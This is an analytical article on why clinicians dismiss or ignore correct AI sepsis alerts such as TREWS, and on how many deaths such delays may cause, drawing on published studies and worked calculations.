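In the adoption study, Henry and colleagues report that TREWS screened 469,419 visits over two years and flagged 31,591 of them, including the 8,033 with sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts at some point, and 73% within three hours. For patients with sepsis, they evaluated 95% of the alerts but confirmed only 71% of those. These figures come from the study's July 2021 preprint and may differ from those in the later journal version.

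The same log gives very different results depending on the time limit and the denominator.

| Time since the alert | Correct alerts evaluated | Confirmed, as a share of those evaluated | Confirmed, as a share of all correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 54% | 73% | 39% |
| Within 3 hours | 74% | 73% | 54% |
| Within 6 hours | 81% | 72% | 58% |
| At any time | 95% | 71% | 67% |

A hospital could truthfully report from this log that clinicians responded to 95% of correct alerts, or that they confirmed 39% of correct alerts within an hour. The last column is the useful measure for time-sensitive care. Henry and colleagues emphasise the 89%. Two of these researchers and Johns Hopkins University stand to earn money from the system through a licensing agreement.

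The third column hardly changes because each row also counts the earlier answers. Clinicians confirmed 73% of the correct alerts they answered within three hours and 65% of those they answered later. Some slow answers may therefore reflect doubt, but clinicians still confirmed most of these alerts.

### Which alerts clinicians miss or dismiss

A log doesn't record what the doctor thought before the alert, so nobody can calculate relative AI reliance from it. Henry and colleagues came close by looking only at patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared and received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. Clinicians evaluated the alert within three hours for 3,035 of these 3,775 patients (80%).

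Prompt evaluation of an alert depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Clinicians who had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days were 22% more likely to respond in time, and emergency department staff were 22% more likely to do so than ward staff. On units that had received an unusually large number of alerts in the past day, clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate a new one in time.

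To study wrongful dismissals, Henry and colleagues also required that patients had received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or left for a hospice or another acute hospital. That left 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts, and clinicians had dismissed 712 (29%) of them. The table gives the likelihood of dismissal, adjusted for the other factors.

| Factor | Change in likelihood of dismissal |
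|---|---|
| Patient more severely ill than the median | 46% higher |
| Typical signs of sepsis missing | 28% higher |
| Alert during the evening shift | 20% higher |
| Alert during the night shift | 19% higher |
| Patient over 70 | 31% lower |
| Clinician had evaluated an alert in the past 30 days | 34% lower |
| Clinician worked in the emergency department | 53% lower |

Typical signs counted as missing if the patient had at most one of three: raised lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. The association between missing signs and dismissed alerts depends heavily on the statistical adjustment, because in the raw data clinicians dismissed alerts at almost the same rate for patients with and without the signs. The higher dismissal rate in sicker patients is more robust, since it appears with and without adjustment. Henry and colleagues suggest that other serious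 conditions may hide the sepsis.

Heavier workloads may explain why clinicians dismiss more alerts in the evening and at night. But after adjustment, neither a rush of new admissions nor a high number of recent alerts made dismissal more likely, which counts somewhat against that explanation. The effect of recent use is also hard to interpret, because clinicians may come to trust the system by using it, or use it because they already trust it.

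### Mistakes in counting underuse from a log

Hospitals measure responses to alerts in different ways. Mirugwe contrasts TREWS with the Epic sepsis model, which had a 13% acknowledgement rate, and gives much of the credit for TREWS's better results to the nurses and intensivists who helped design it. He may be right, but the 13% isn't comparable with the 89% for TREWS. The Epic figure is a share of all firings, probably including many repeats for the same patient, whereas the TREWS figure is a share of patient visits. If an alert fires ten times for one patient and a nurse responds once, the response rate is 10% by firing and 100% by patient.

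A log also misses whatever clinicians do outside the tool. A hospital can partly correct for this by matching the log to its records of antibiotic, lactate and culture orders. But clinicians might have placed some of those orders without the alert, so this method may count advice as followed when they never saw it. The number of alerts that changed care probably lies between the count from the log alone and the count after matching.

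The clicks have some connection with care. In the adoption study, clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner when they confirmed the alert promptly, and a later study linked a response within three hours to a 3.3 percentage point reduction in in-hospital mortality, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. A dismissal can also be useful if the doctor decides against sepsis for now but checks on the patient again an hour later. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues more broadly that studies of trust, reliance and acceptance overlook other kinds of value that AI can provide to clinicians.

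Diagnosis labels cause a more serious problem. Henry and colleagues identified sepsis from organ dysfunction together with orders that indicated a suspected infection. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, the records contain no suspected infection, so the patient doesn't count as having sepsis and the dismissal looks correct. The problem is worse in the analysis of wrongful dismissals, which includes only patients who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics. It leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, whom underuse may have harmed most.

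The stricter rules offer some reassurance about the opposite error, in which the label is wrong and the doctor was right to dismiss the alert. Under the broad definition, clinicians dismissed 27% of the correct alerts that they evaluated within three hours. Under the stricter rules, which count only patients who had a substantial course of antibiotics and no order before the alert, they dismissed 29%. If mistaken labels accounted for most of the apparent wrongful dismissals, the stricter rules should have lowered this share. To find the missed cases, a hospital would need reviewers who don't know how the clinician responded to read a sample of charts with dismissed or unanswered alerts, including those of patients who never got antibiotics.

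The last mistake is to treat silence as disagreement. Clinicians failed to confirm 3,722 correct TREWS alerts within three hours. Subtracting the published totals, and assuming that nobody changed a recorded answer, gives this breakdown:

| What happened to the alert | Correct alerts |
|---|---|
| Dismissed within three hours | 1,632 |
| Dismissed later | 583 |
| Confirmed, but after three hours | 1,077 |
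| Never answered | 430 |

Clinicians disagreed with 2,215 of these alerts, or 60%. They agreed with another 1,077, but too late to meet the three-hour limit. The log does not show whether clinicians agreed with the remaining 430.

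## Finding out why the advice is not followed

The TREWS log records which correct alerts clinicians dismissed, but not why. A doctor might dismiss an alert because the last three were wrong, or because this patient looks well. The remedy depends on the reason. A training session about the software's accuracy won't help a doctor who already trusts the alerts but has no time to read them.

### Loss of trust after a visible error

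People often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperforms human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues documented this algorithm aversion in 2015, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). In 2019, however, Logg and colleagues identified conditions under which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and Castelo and colleagues found that aversion is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, which is how many doctors would describe diagnosis.

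Hospital work probably makes the problem worse, because doctors see the software's errors more reliably than their own. A doctor who responds to a false alert finds the patient well at the bedside, but a doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert may have gone home by the time the patient deteriorates on another ward. In the interviews with 20 TREWS users, Henry and colleagues asked what would convince clinicians to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. Some wanted clinical trial evidence. Others said they would need to see a patient turn out to have sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

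Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested how people respond to repeated errors. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right. The first four recommendations were right, the next two were wrong, and 11 of the 21 were wrong overall.

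Trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale from the first case to the last, and only in one of the two sets of cases. Participants saw the AI fail more than half the time but still overrelied on it far more than they underused it. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The 16% may be too high because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. If all 50 were for correct recommendations, participants actively rejected only 9% of the correct advice.

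The experiment is weak evidence about hospitals, though. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their professions, and they lost only ten points in a game for a mistake. A nurse who wakes a doctor at three in the morning for a false alarm faces more serious consequences and may remember the mistake longer.

A hospital can check whether visible errors make its clinicians less likely to respond to alerts by comparing each clinician's response rate before and after they handle a false alarm. If errors are the cause, that clinician's rate should drop while the rates of colleagues on the same ward stay about the same.

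### False alarms and alert fatigue

Frequent false alarms can make staff respond to fewer alerts. They learn that the alerts are usually wrong, and they pay less attention to each one because there are so many (alert fatigue).

A clinician who correctly learns that most alerts are wrong isn't showing mistrust. But individual clinicians see few alerts, so they can easily reach the wrong conclusion. If 20% of a system's alerts are correct, a clinician who handles ten of them has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never seeing a correct one. In a hospital with 100 such clinicians, about 11 would have good reason, from their own experience, to believe that the system doesn't work. With the 7.6% positive predictive value of the first Epic model in the Texas emergency departments, the number would be about 45.

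The hospital can easily check for this kind of mistrust by asking staff how many of the last 20 flagged patients they think had sepsis and comparing their answers with the system's measured positive predictive value. If the true figure is four and staff guess one, they mistrust the system. If they guess four and still leave alerts unopened, something else is the cause.

The TREWS interviewees also described the hospital's previous alert, a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. All of them preferred TREWS. They remembered the old alert as seldom right and as firing repeatedly for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician called it "irritating" because it prompted them to order another lactate test every time they opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

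The hospital had no usable records of the old alert, so its accuracy there is unknown. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by similar rules had sepsis. The second Epic version wasn't much more accurate at some of the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, which suggests that the repetition may have annoyed people as much as the errors did.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and also reported that frequent false alarms and interfaces that fitted badly into clinicians' work increased the burden of review and disrupted the task.

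Fatigue should appear in a log as alerts that go without a prompt answer. This happened on TREWS units after a rush of alerts, when clinicians answered slightly fewer new ones promptly but were no more likely to dismiss them. If dismissals had risen too, a better explanation would have been that clinicians trusted the alerts less.

### Alerts that come too early or too late

The TREWS interviewees greatly valued seeing the patient to check whether an alert was right. But when an alert comes early, a patient who will develop sepsis in four hours can look as well as one with a false alarm, and the doctor then cannot tell them apart at the bedside. Henry and colleagues concluded that clinicians may reject predictions that come too early to verify, and may then trust the system less.

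This is an awkward trade-off because early warning is the main reason to have the system. The TREWS team gave up some lead time by waiting for a sign that clinicians could check. The clinicians who wanted trial evidence were asking for another way to justify acting that didn't depend on what they could see in the patient.

Doctors are right to ignore a late alert about sepsis they are already treating, but the habit can carry over to the next alert, which may identify a case they have missed. Henry and colleagues' interviewees said they had not come to trust the old alert because it repeated diagnoses they already knew.

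A hospital can distinguish these problems by comparing, for each correct alert, when the alert fired, when the first abnormal sign appeared in the record, and when a clinician first ordered a culture or antibiotics. If alerts come too early for clinicians to believe them, dismissals should be more common among patients who had no abnormal signs yet, as they were in the adjusted TREWS analysis. If the alerts are redundant, most unanswered ones will have come after the orders.

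### Confidence in one's own judgement

Physicians who used TREWS told Henry and colleagues that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis, but said this was different from being swayed by it. They saw the diagnosis as their responsibility and didn't think the software could match their judgement.

Clinicians underweight AI advice when they let it influence them less than its accuracy warrants. They can do this without mistrusting the AI. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a doctor 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI alone is right in 24% of cases (0.8 × 0.3), and the doctor alone is right in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). When they disagree, the AI is right 63% of the time (24/38).

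Suppose the doctor knows that the AI is 80% accurate but believes her own accuracy is 90%. She would expect only the AI to be right in 8% of cases and only herself to be right in 18%, so the AI would be right in 31% of their disagreements. She will therefore keep her own answer every time. Her opinion of the AI is already accurate, so telling her more about the software won't help, and she needs to know how often she is wrong instead.

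A doctor can also give advice some weight but too little. Let w be the weight, with 1 for full weight and 0 for none. The doctor's estimate after an alert is then

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity / (1 − specificity))^w

For a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the term in brackets is 0.8/0.1, or 8. A doctor who thought a patient had a 3% chance of sepsis should raise that estimate to 20% after an alert, if the alert gets full weight. At half weight, the estimate rises only to 8%. If treatment is worthwhile above 10%, a doctor who gives the alert half weight decides not to treat.

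However, half weight isn't necessarily a mistake. The formula assumes that the alert adds evidence the doctor didn't have, but the doctor and the software often use the same blood pressure and blood tests. If the doctor has already taken full account of everything the model uses, the right weight is zero. The right weight has to be measured, and it will be lower for a doctor who has just examined the patient than for one reading an alert about a patient two floors away.

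One way to tell whether clinicians underuse AI advice is to compare their decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* makes this comparison for critical care physicians. If always following the advice would have produced more optimal treatments, the physicians gave it too little weight overall, though blind acceptance might still be wrong in particular cases. The researchers also looked for partial influence, which a record of only acceptance and rejection would miss. They placed the treatments on a grid and recorded whether physicians chose one the AI had mentioned, one next to it, or something else.

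Confidence can also stop clinicians from asking for advice. Clinicians in a group of Kenyan clinics sometimes skipped their language-model tool when a case looked familiar, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*.

A hospital can check whether overconfidence is the cause by having reviewers judge a sample of cases where its clinicians and the AI disagreed, without knowing which answer came from which. It can then ask the same clinicians how often they think they were right and how accurate they think the AI is. Overconfidence is the likely cause if their estimates of their own accuracy are well above the reviewers' count and their estimates of the AI's accuracy are about right.

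### Fear of blame

Fear of blame can push clinicians either to ignore AI recommendations or to follow them. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may seem to have let a computer do the thinking, but ignoring a correct one leaves a timestamped record that the doctor was warned.

Experiments with the public support the worry about looking dependent on AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians who differed in whether and how they used AI. Physicians who used it for diagnosis scored 3.66 for competence, compared with 3.85 when AI wasn't mentioned. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment with them (3.16 against 3.61). Ratings were lower even when the physician used AI only for administration, so people seem to have been reacting to AI in general rather than to the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

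Doctors may also expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians read about a physician managing an adult's diabetes with or without AI. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins, one of the researchers, said that peers can see doctors who use AI for medical decisions as less capable, and that this stigma may be an obstacle to better care.

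These experiments measured reputation, not legal liability. Participants did not judge malpractice claims, and no patient in the stories was harmed by a delay. In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether the care met the accepted standard and whether a failure to meet it caused the injury. A slightly lower competence rating from strangers doesn't predict a court's findings on either question, so neither experiment is evidence of how courts treat a doctor who overrides a correct alert. Diabetes management also differs greatly from emergency sepsis care, where few patients know or care which software prompted the antibiotics.

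There is little direct evidence that blame causes underuse. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but seldom test it. Several TREWS interviewees worried instead that regulators might use such systems to standardise care and press clinicians to treat for sepsis when they believed the patient didn't have it. That would lead to overtreatment, although a clinician who resents the pressure might also resist the alert.

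Clinicians using TREWS openly dismissed about five times as many correct alerts as they left unanswered, so fear of putting a disagreement on record doesn't seem to have been common. A clinician with that fear would probably open the alert and leave it unanswered.

### Workload and poor fit with the work

SHAKED is a decision-support system that combines several large language models. Researchers tested it for four weeks in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the tool and a parallel unit didn't. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which covered 1,138 patients and appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

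Use also fell during shifts, with the odds that a physician would open SHAKED dropping by 28% for each additional hour worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). A physician with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight.

Mistrust is a poor explanation for the decline within shifts, because physicians would have to lose faith in the software every day and regain it before the next shift. The odds of their using SHAKED were also about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they chose the tasks where it was worth the effort.

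Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but hours on shift are only a rough measure of it. *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023) makes this point about earlier research, noting that a doctor on a run of night shifts isn't necessarily fatigued and that one starting a first day shift may have slept badly. Its researchers tried to measure fatigue more directly by training a model to use the wording of emergency doctors' notes to predict how many days they had worked in the past week. There is no similar measure for SHAKED, so the decline could equally come from the department filling up or from doctors starting fewer new consultations as they prepare to hand over.

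The decline over the four weeks is harder to explain. In odds, it was about as large as the drop over five hours of a single shift. Some physicians may have come to mistrust the system, although the reviewers found almost nothing wrong with its output. Others may have tried it because it was new, then found that it mostly suggested what they had already thought of. The reviewers rated whether the output was appropriate but not whether it was useful to the physician. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance. If opening the tool saved little time and seldom changed a decision, tired physicians had good reason to stop using it.

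The decline also isn't underuse in the strict sense, because physicians who never opened SHAKED had no advice to reject. But it is a warning for time-sensitive care, because a tool that staff have to open will probably get the least use late in a shift, when they may need it most.

Software can also reduce workload. TREWS users described the system as a "second pair of eyes", and emergency staff used it to decide whom to see next. But they had too little time to explore its more advanced features, such as the display showing which measurements had contributed to an alert.

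A hospital that suspects that workload is the reason should plot responses to alerts by hour of shift and, separately, by week since launch. It should also check whether clinicians who respond late mostly agree with the alert. Those who do were probably busy or hadn't seen it.

### How much of this is mistrust?

The best evidence that mistrust matters in urgent care comes from a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, most of them in intensive care. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) found that 75% would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill patient or an undiagnosed emergency patient. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for those in intensive care. In Choudhury and colleagues' written cases, participants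 likewise trusted the advice about half a point less when they considered the diagnosis difficult.

The survey cannot show whether the clinicians' answers were too low, because its questions were about hypothetical situations, not a particular system with a known error rate. The 44% therefore should not be read as the share of clinicians who judge AI correctly, or the rest as mistrustful. Clinicians may think that AI is equally accurate for both kinds of patient but want more certainty when an error could kill. Also, 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice. Of the 22 who had, 17 were at least moderately confident in its recommendations.

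The 11 follow-up interviews suggest that clinicians care about control as well as accuracy. Ten preferred opt-in alerts when they compared mock-ups, which fits what TREWS users said about keeping the final decision. The interviewees were volunteers, and several researchers were involved in a trial of the kind of alert they were testing.

Other surveys find much higher trust. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations, and 49% said they trusted them strongly. The gap between 44% and 82% is probably due as much to differences in the questions and settings as to differences between the doctors. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-reports.

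A randomised experiment from October 2026 avoids that problem by measuring what physicians did with the advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. This is good evidence against the idea that doctors routinely discount advice because a machine produced it.

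The result doesn't rule out underuse, because doctors could give too little weight to both human and AI advice. It also provides little evidence about mistrust that builds up on the job, because reading a written consultation is unlike getting the fourth sepsis alert of the night. A doctor with no prejudice against AI could still have learned to ignore that alert.

A general dislike of AI seems to explain little of the underuse. Mistrust learned from a particular system's false alarms is a more plausible cause, but the SHAKED results and the late TREWS confirmations suggest that clinicians leave much correct advice unused because they lack time or expect little benefit from opening it. The contribution of each cause will differ between hospitals, and no study has yet measured what share of a single hospital's unused correct alerts each cause explains.

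### Telling the causes apart locally

A hospital can start with a few dozen correct alerts that clinicians dismissed, missed or answered late, and interview the people involved within a day or two of each alert, while they still remember the patient. The group interviewed has to include staff who rarely open alerts. The TREWS interviewees all used the system, at a hospital where adoption was high, so they couldn't explain why someone would ignore it altogether.

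Different causes can produce the same log entries, and clinicians don't always know why they ignored a recommendation, so the evidence is more convincing when the logs and the clinicians' own explanations agree.

| Likely cause | Pattern in the log | What clinicians say |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | A clinician responds less after handling a false alarm, but colleagues don't | They recall a particular case the AI got wrong |
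| Mistrust learned from false alarms | Dismissals are common at all hours and for all kinds of patient | They guess that far fewer alerts are correct than really are |
| Alert fatigue | More alerts go unanswered after a busy day of alerts | They know an alert may be right but have stopped noticing them |
| Alert too early | Dismissals cluster among patients without abnormal signs | The patient looked well and there was nothing to check |
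| Alert too late | Cultures or antibiotics were on order before the alert | They were already treating the patient |
| Overconfidence | Reviewers side with the AI in most disagreements | They rate the AI fairly but overestimate their own accuracy |
| Fear of blame | Clinicians open alerts but neither confirm nor dismiss them | They worry about how the record will look |
| Workload or poor fit | Responses fall with hours on shift, and late answers are mostly confirmations | They agreed with the alert but saw it late or had no time |

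## Estimating the harm from unanswered sepsis alerts

Clinicians at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals failed to confirm 3,722 correct TREWS alerts within three hours. Some of those patients were already getting antibiotics and weren't harmed by the delay, while others may have died because treatment came late. Researchers can't ethically assign doctors at random to ignore correct alerts, so they have to estimate the harm by comparing patients whose doctors responded quickly with patients whose doctors didn't.

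### The TREWS outcome study

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients over two years, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The 2022 analysis covers the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before clinicians had started antibiotics.

| | Alert confirmed within three hours | Alert not confirmed within three hours |
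|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,220 | 2,657 |
| Died in hospital | 14.6% | 19.2% |

The raw difference in mortality was 4.6 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' symptoms and severity of illness, it was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 33 deaths per 1,000 patients. Patients with a prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Earlier antibiotics may explain the difference. In the adoption study, doctors ordered them 1.85 hours sooner (1.66 to 2.00) after a prompt confirmation than when they dismissed the alert or didn't evaluate it. If slow responses caused the whole adjusted difference, they led to about 88 deaths among the 2,657 patients.

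The study is evidence about responding to an alert, so it is more useful for estimating the harm of underuse than for deciding whether to buy TREWS. Nobody randomised the patients, and all 6,877 had an alert, so the study can't show how many would have died without the system. People still often cite it as evidence that TREWS reduces mortality. Mirugwe calls it a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026), a trade report on the system's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration, makes a similar claim in its headline.

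### Why the difference may not be due to the response

Of the 2,657 patients, 1,840 had alerts that clinicians dismissed or never evaluated, and about 817 had alerts that clinicians confirmed after the three-hour limit. A single death rate for both groups can't show whether disagreement or lateness did more harm. Late confirmations may also come from teams that have too many patients and probably give slower care of every kind.

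Patients with confirmed alerts more often had raised lactate, one of the clearer signs of sepsis. Doctors would have recognised many of these patients early without the software, so some of the confirmed group's advantage probably did not come from the alert. But patients with raised lactate are also more likely to die. If the adjustment missed part of that risk, the confirmed group did better despite being sicker, and the true benefit of a prompt response is larger than 3.3 points.

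The patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed may have been harder to diagnose in ways that the records don't capture. In the French study by Campanelli and colleagues, patients with vague presentations were more likely to die, even after adjustment for the time to antibiotics. Some of the patients whose alerts were dismissed would probably have died no matter how quickly the doctor responded.

A doctor may also click "confirm" to record a diagnosis they have already made. In that case, recognising the sepsis led the doctor both to click and to order antibiotics. Pressing staff to click faster would then improve a hospital's confirmation rate without saving any more patients.

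Adams and colleagues excluded patients who had not received antibiotics 24 hours after the alert. As in the analysis of wrongful dismissals, this exclusion leaves out untreated sepsis, which probably lowers the estimate. But it may also leave out people who never had sepsis and recovered without antibiotics, which would raise it. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

The adjustment also didn't account for differences between clinicians, although these had the strongest link with prompt evaluation in the adoption study. If the doctors who answer alerts quickly also visit their patients more often, the 3.3 points include the benefit of a more attentive doctor.

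*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) rated the study's analysis at high risk of bias. The rating came from a checklist for studies of prediction models, so it isn't a specific judgement on the mortality comparison. Some of the study's researchers had financial ties to the system, as in the adoption study, so an independent replication would help. Most of the problems that would clearly bias the estimate in one direction would exaggerate the harm, so 33 deaths per 1,000 is more likely to be too high than too low.

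### Estimating deaths from the delay alone

Another approach is to estimate how many deaths the delay in antibiotics would cause. This requires the death rate with a prompt response, the length of the delay, and the effect of each hour of delay on the death rate.

In the confirmed group, 14.6% of patients died, so the odds of death were 0.146/0.854, or 0.171. If each hour of delay multiplies the odds by 1.08, roughly the effect reported in observational studies, a delay of 1.85 hours multiplies them by 1.08^1.85, or 1.153. The new odds are 0.197, which gives a death rate of 0.197/1.197, or about 16.5%. On this assumption, the delay causes about 19 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, whereas the direct comparison gives 33.

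The result depends heavily on the hourly figure:

| Odds of death multiplied each hour by | Death rate after a 1.85-hour delay | Extra deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 15.5% | 9 |
| 1.08 | 16.5% | 19 |
| 1.12 | 17.4% | 28 |
| 1.14 | 17.9% | 33 |

Chance alone could explain the gap between 19 and 33 deaths per 1,000, because the confidence interval for the direct comparison runs from 17 to 51. Confounding could also explain it, or the direct comparison may capture real benefits that the calculation omits, since a doctor who recognises sepsis also orders fluids, repeats blood tests and watches the patient more closely.

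The calculation also assumes that every patient waited an extra 1.85 hours, but that number is a difference between medians, which barely reflects the longest waits. Suppose nine patients in ten wait an extra 1.85 hours and the tenth waits an extra 15. The median extra wait is still 1.85 hours. If the odds of death keep rising by 8% an hour, the tenth patient's risk of death rises from 14.6% to about 35%, and the average across all ten is 37 extra deaths per 1,000. A small number of very long delays could therefore account for the whole gap, although assuming the same hourly effect for 15 hours is a stretch.

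The hourly figure comes from observational studies with much the same confounding as the TREWS comparison. Both estimates could therefore be too high, so they aren't a lower and an upper limit.

### How much each hour matters

Doctors disagree about whether an hour's delay matters for everyone with suspected sepsis. Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, studied 34,087 emergency patients in California whose doctors had ordered tests or treatment for possible sepsis. They excluded patients already in shock and used two deep-learning models to sort the rest by whether sepsis was probable or only possible, and whether shock was likely.

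The table gives the share of patients at the San Diego hospitals who died or went into hospice care, by time from arrival to antibiotics. It omits a fourth group, patients with possible sepsis and likely shock, because there were only 124 of them.

| Risk group | Under 1 hour | 1–3 hours | Over 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis probable, shock likely | 20.4% | 24.7% | 23.4% |
| Sepsis probable, shock unlikely | 4.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
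| Sepsis possible, shock unlikely | 1.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

For patients with probable sepsis, antibiotics given after the first hour were associated with 29% higher adjusted odds of death if shock was likely and 39% higher if it wasn't. For patients with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, the researchers found no clear effect. The 1.0% in the bottom row is uncertain because it is based on only four deaths.

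These results don't fit the assumption that each hour of delay does equal harm. Gross and colleagues also compared patients treated before and after three hours, and found no clear difference in either group with probable sepsis. One explanation is that most of the harm occurs in the first hour. Another is that doctors treat the sickest patients fastest, which makes early treatment look less useful than it is. The researchers repeated the analysis on 4,322 patients at the Irvine hospital, where none of the one-hour comparisons was statistically significant.

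This study measured time from the patient's arrival, whereas the 1.85-hour delay in the TREWS data started with the alert. A patient whose alert fires three hours after arrival has already missed the first hour. If that hour matters most, unanswered alerts may cause fewer than 19 deaths per 1,000.

Randomised evidence is scarcer. Gross and colleagues cite a European trial in which emergency departments tried to complete a set of sepsis treatments within one hour. Patients got antibiotics after an average of 40 minutes, compared with 113 minutes under the more lenient approach, and the researchers found no reduction in deaths. This is evidence against a very large effect of early antibiotics, but only weak evidence against the estimate of 1.08 per hour, because at that rate a 73-minute delay would raise a 10% death rate only to about 10.9%. A trial would need roughly 38,000 patients to detect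 that difference reliably, far more than this one had.

Conlon and colleagues' Michigan study, a rough check from outside these hospitals, found an adjusted difference of 21 deaths per 1,000 between prompt and late antibiotics, close to the 19 calculated here. The lengths of delay differed, however, so some of the agreement is luck.

### Using a hospital's own numbers

A hospital can repeat the calculation with its own records. Let p be the death rate among patients with sepsis whose correct alerts got a prompt response, r the factor by which each hour multiplies the odds of death, and d the extra hours a patient waited. The death rate after the delay is

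p × r^d / (1 − p + p × r^d)

Subtracting p gives the added risk for each patient, and multiplying that by the number of delayed patients gives the expected number of deaths.

Suppose a hospital has 300 correct alerts a year for patients who aren't yet on antibiotics, and staff don't respond to 100 of them in time. Pharmacy records show that 30 of those 100 patients got antibiotics as quickly as patients whose alerts were answered, so the delay affected only 70. Those 70 waited an extra 2.5 hours, and the death rate with a prompt response is 10%. If each hour of delay multiplies the odds of death by 1.08, their death rate rises to 11.9%, or about 1.3 extra deaths a year. Multipliers of 1.04 and 1.12 give 0.6 and 2.0 extra deaths.

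The hospital has to subtract those 30 patients, because multiplying the added risk by all 100 unanswered alerts would overstate the harm by more than 40%. It should also calculate the added risk for each patient and add up the results, since an average or median wait hides the few very long delays that may account for much of the harm.

Patients with unanswered alerts may already have been sicker, so the death rate in the promptly treated group may be too low to use as p. The hospital can instead start from the observed death rate among the delayed patients and work backwards. For the 2,657 TREWS patients, that rate was 19.2%. Dividing the corresponding odds by 1.153 and converting back gives a death rate of 17.1% without the delay, or 21 avoidable deaths per 1,000 patients. This is close to the first estimate, so uncertainty about the hourly effect matters much more than the choice of baseline.

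A hospital can't check an estimate of this size by counting deaths. With 70 patients and a death rate of 10%, it would expect seven deaths, but the number would often be five or nine by chance. It could easily see a reduction of 1.3 deaths in a year when nothing had improved, or miss a real reduction. Time to antibiotics is a better measure of whether underuse is falling, provided the hospital also looks at the longest delays.

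### Having an alert compared with having none

Trials that switch an alert on for some patients and off for others avoid comparing attentive doctors with busy ones. But they measure the alert's average effect over all patients, not the harm from leaving an alert unanswered, and an alert helps only the patients whose treatment it speeds up. Suppose an alert gets antibiotics to a third of patients with sepsis 1.85 hours sooner, and this saves 19 lives per 1,000 of those patients. The benefit over all patients with sepsis is then about 6 lives per 1,000. A trial would need around 50,000 patients with sepsis in each group to detect it.

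No sepsis alert trial has come close to that, and the smaller ones mostly measure the speed of treatment. Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya, in *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, report a cluster-randomised trial in one Thai emergency department. According to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the alert raised the share of patients with sepsis who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% (of 318 in the control group) to 68.4% (of 256 in the alert group).

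The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. At 1.08 per hour, four minutes would save less than one life per 1,000. But the share of patients who waited more than three hours or got no antibiotics fell from 11.0% to 5.5%. If the alert saves lives, it probably does so among those patients, and the median can't reflect that benefit.

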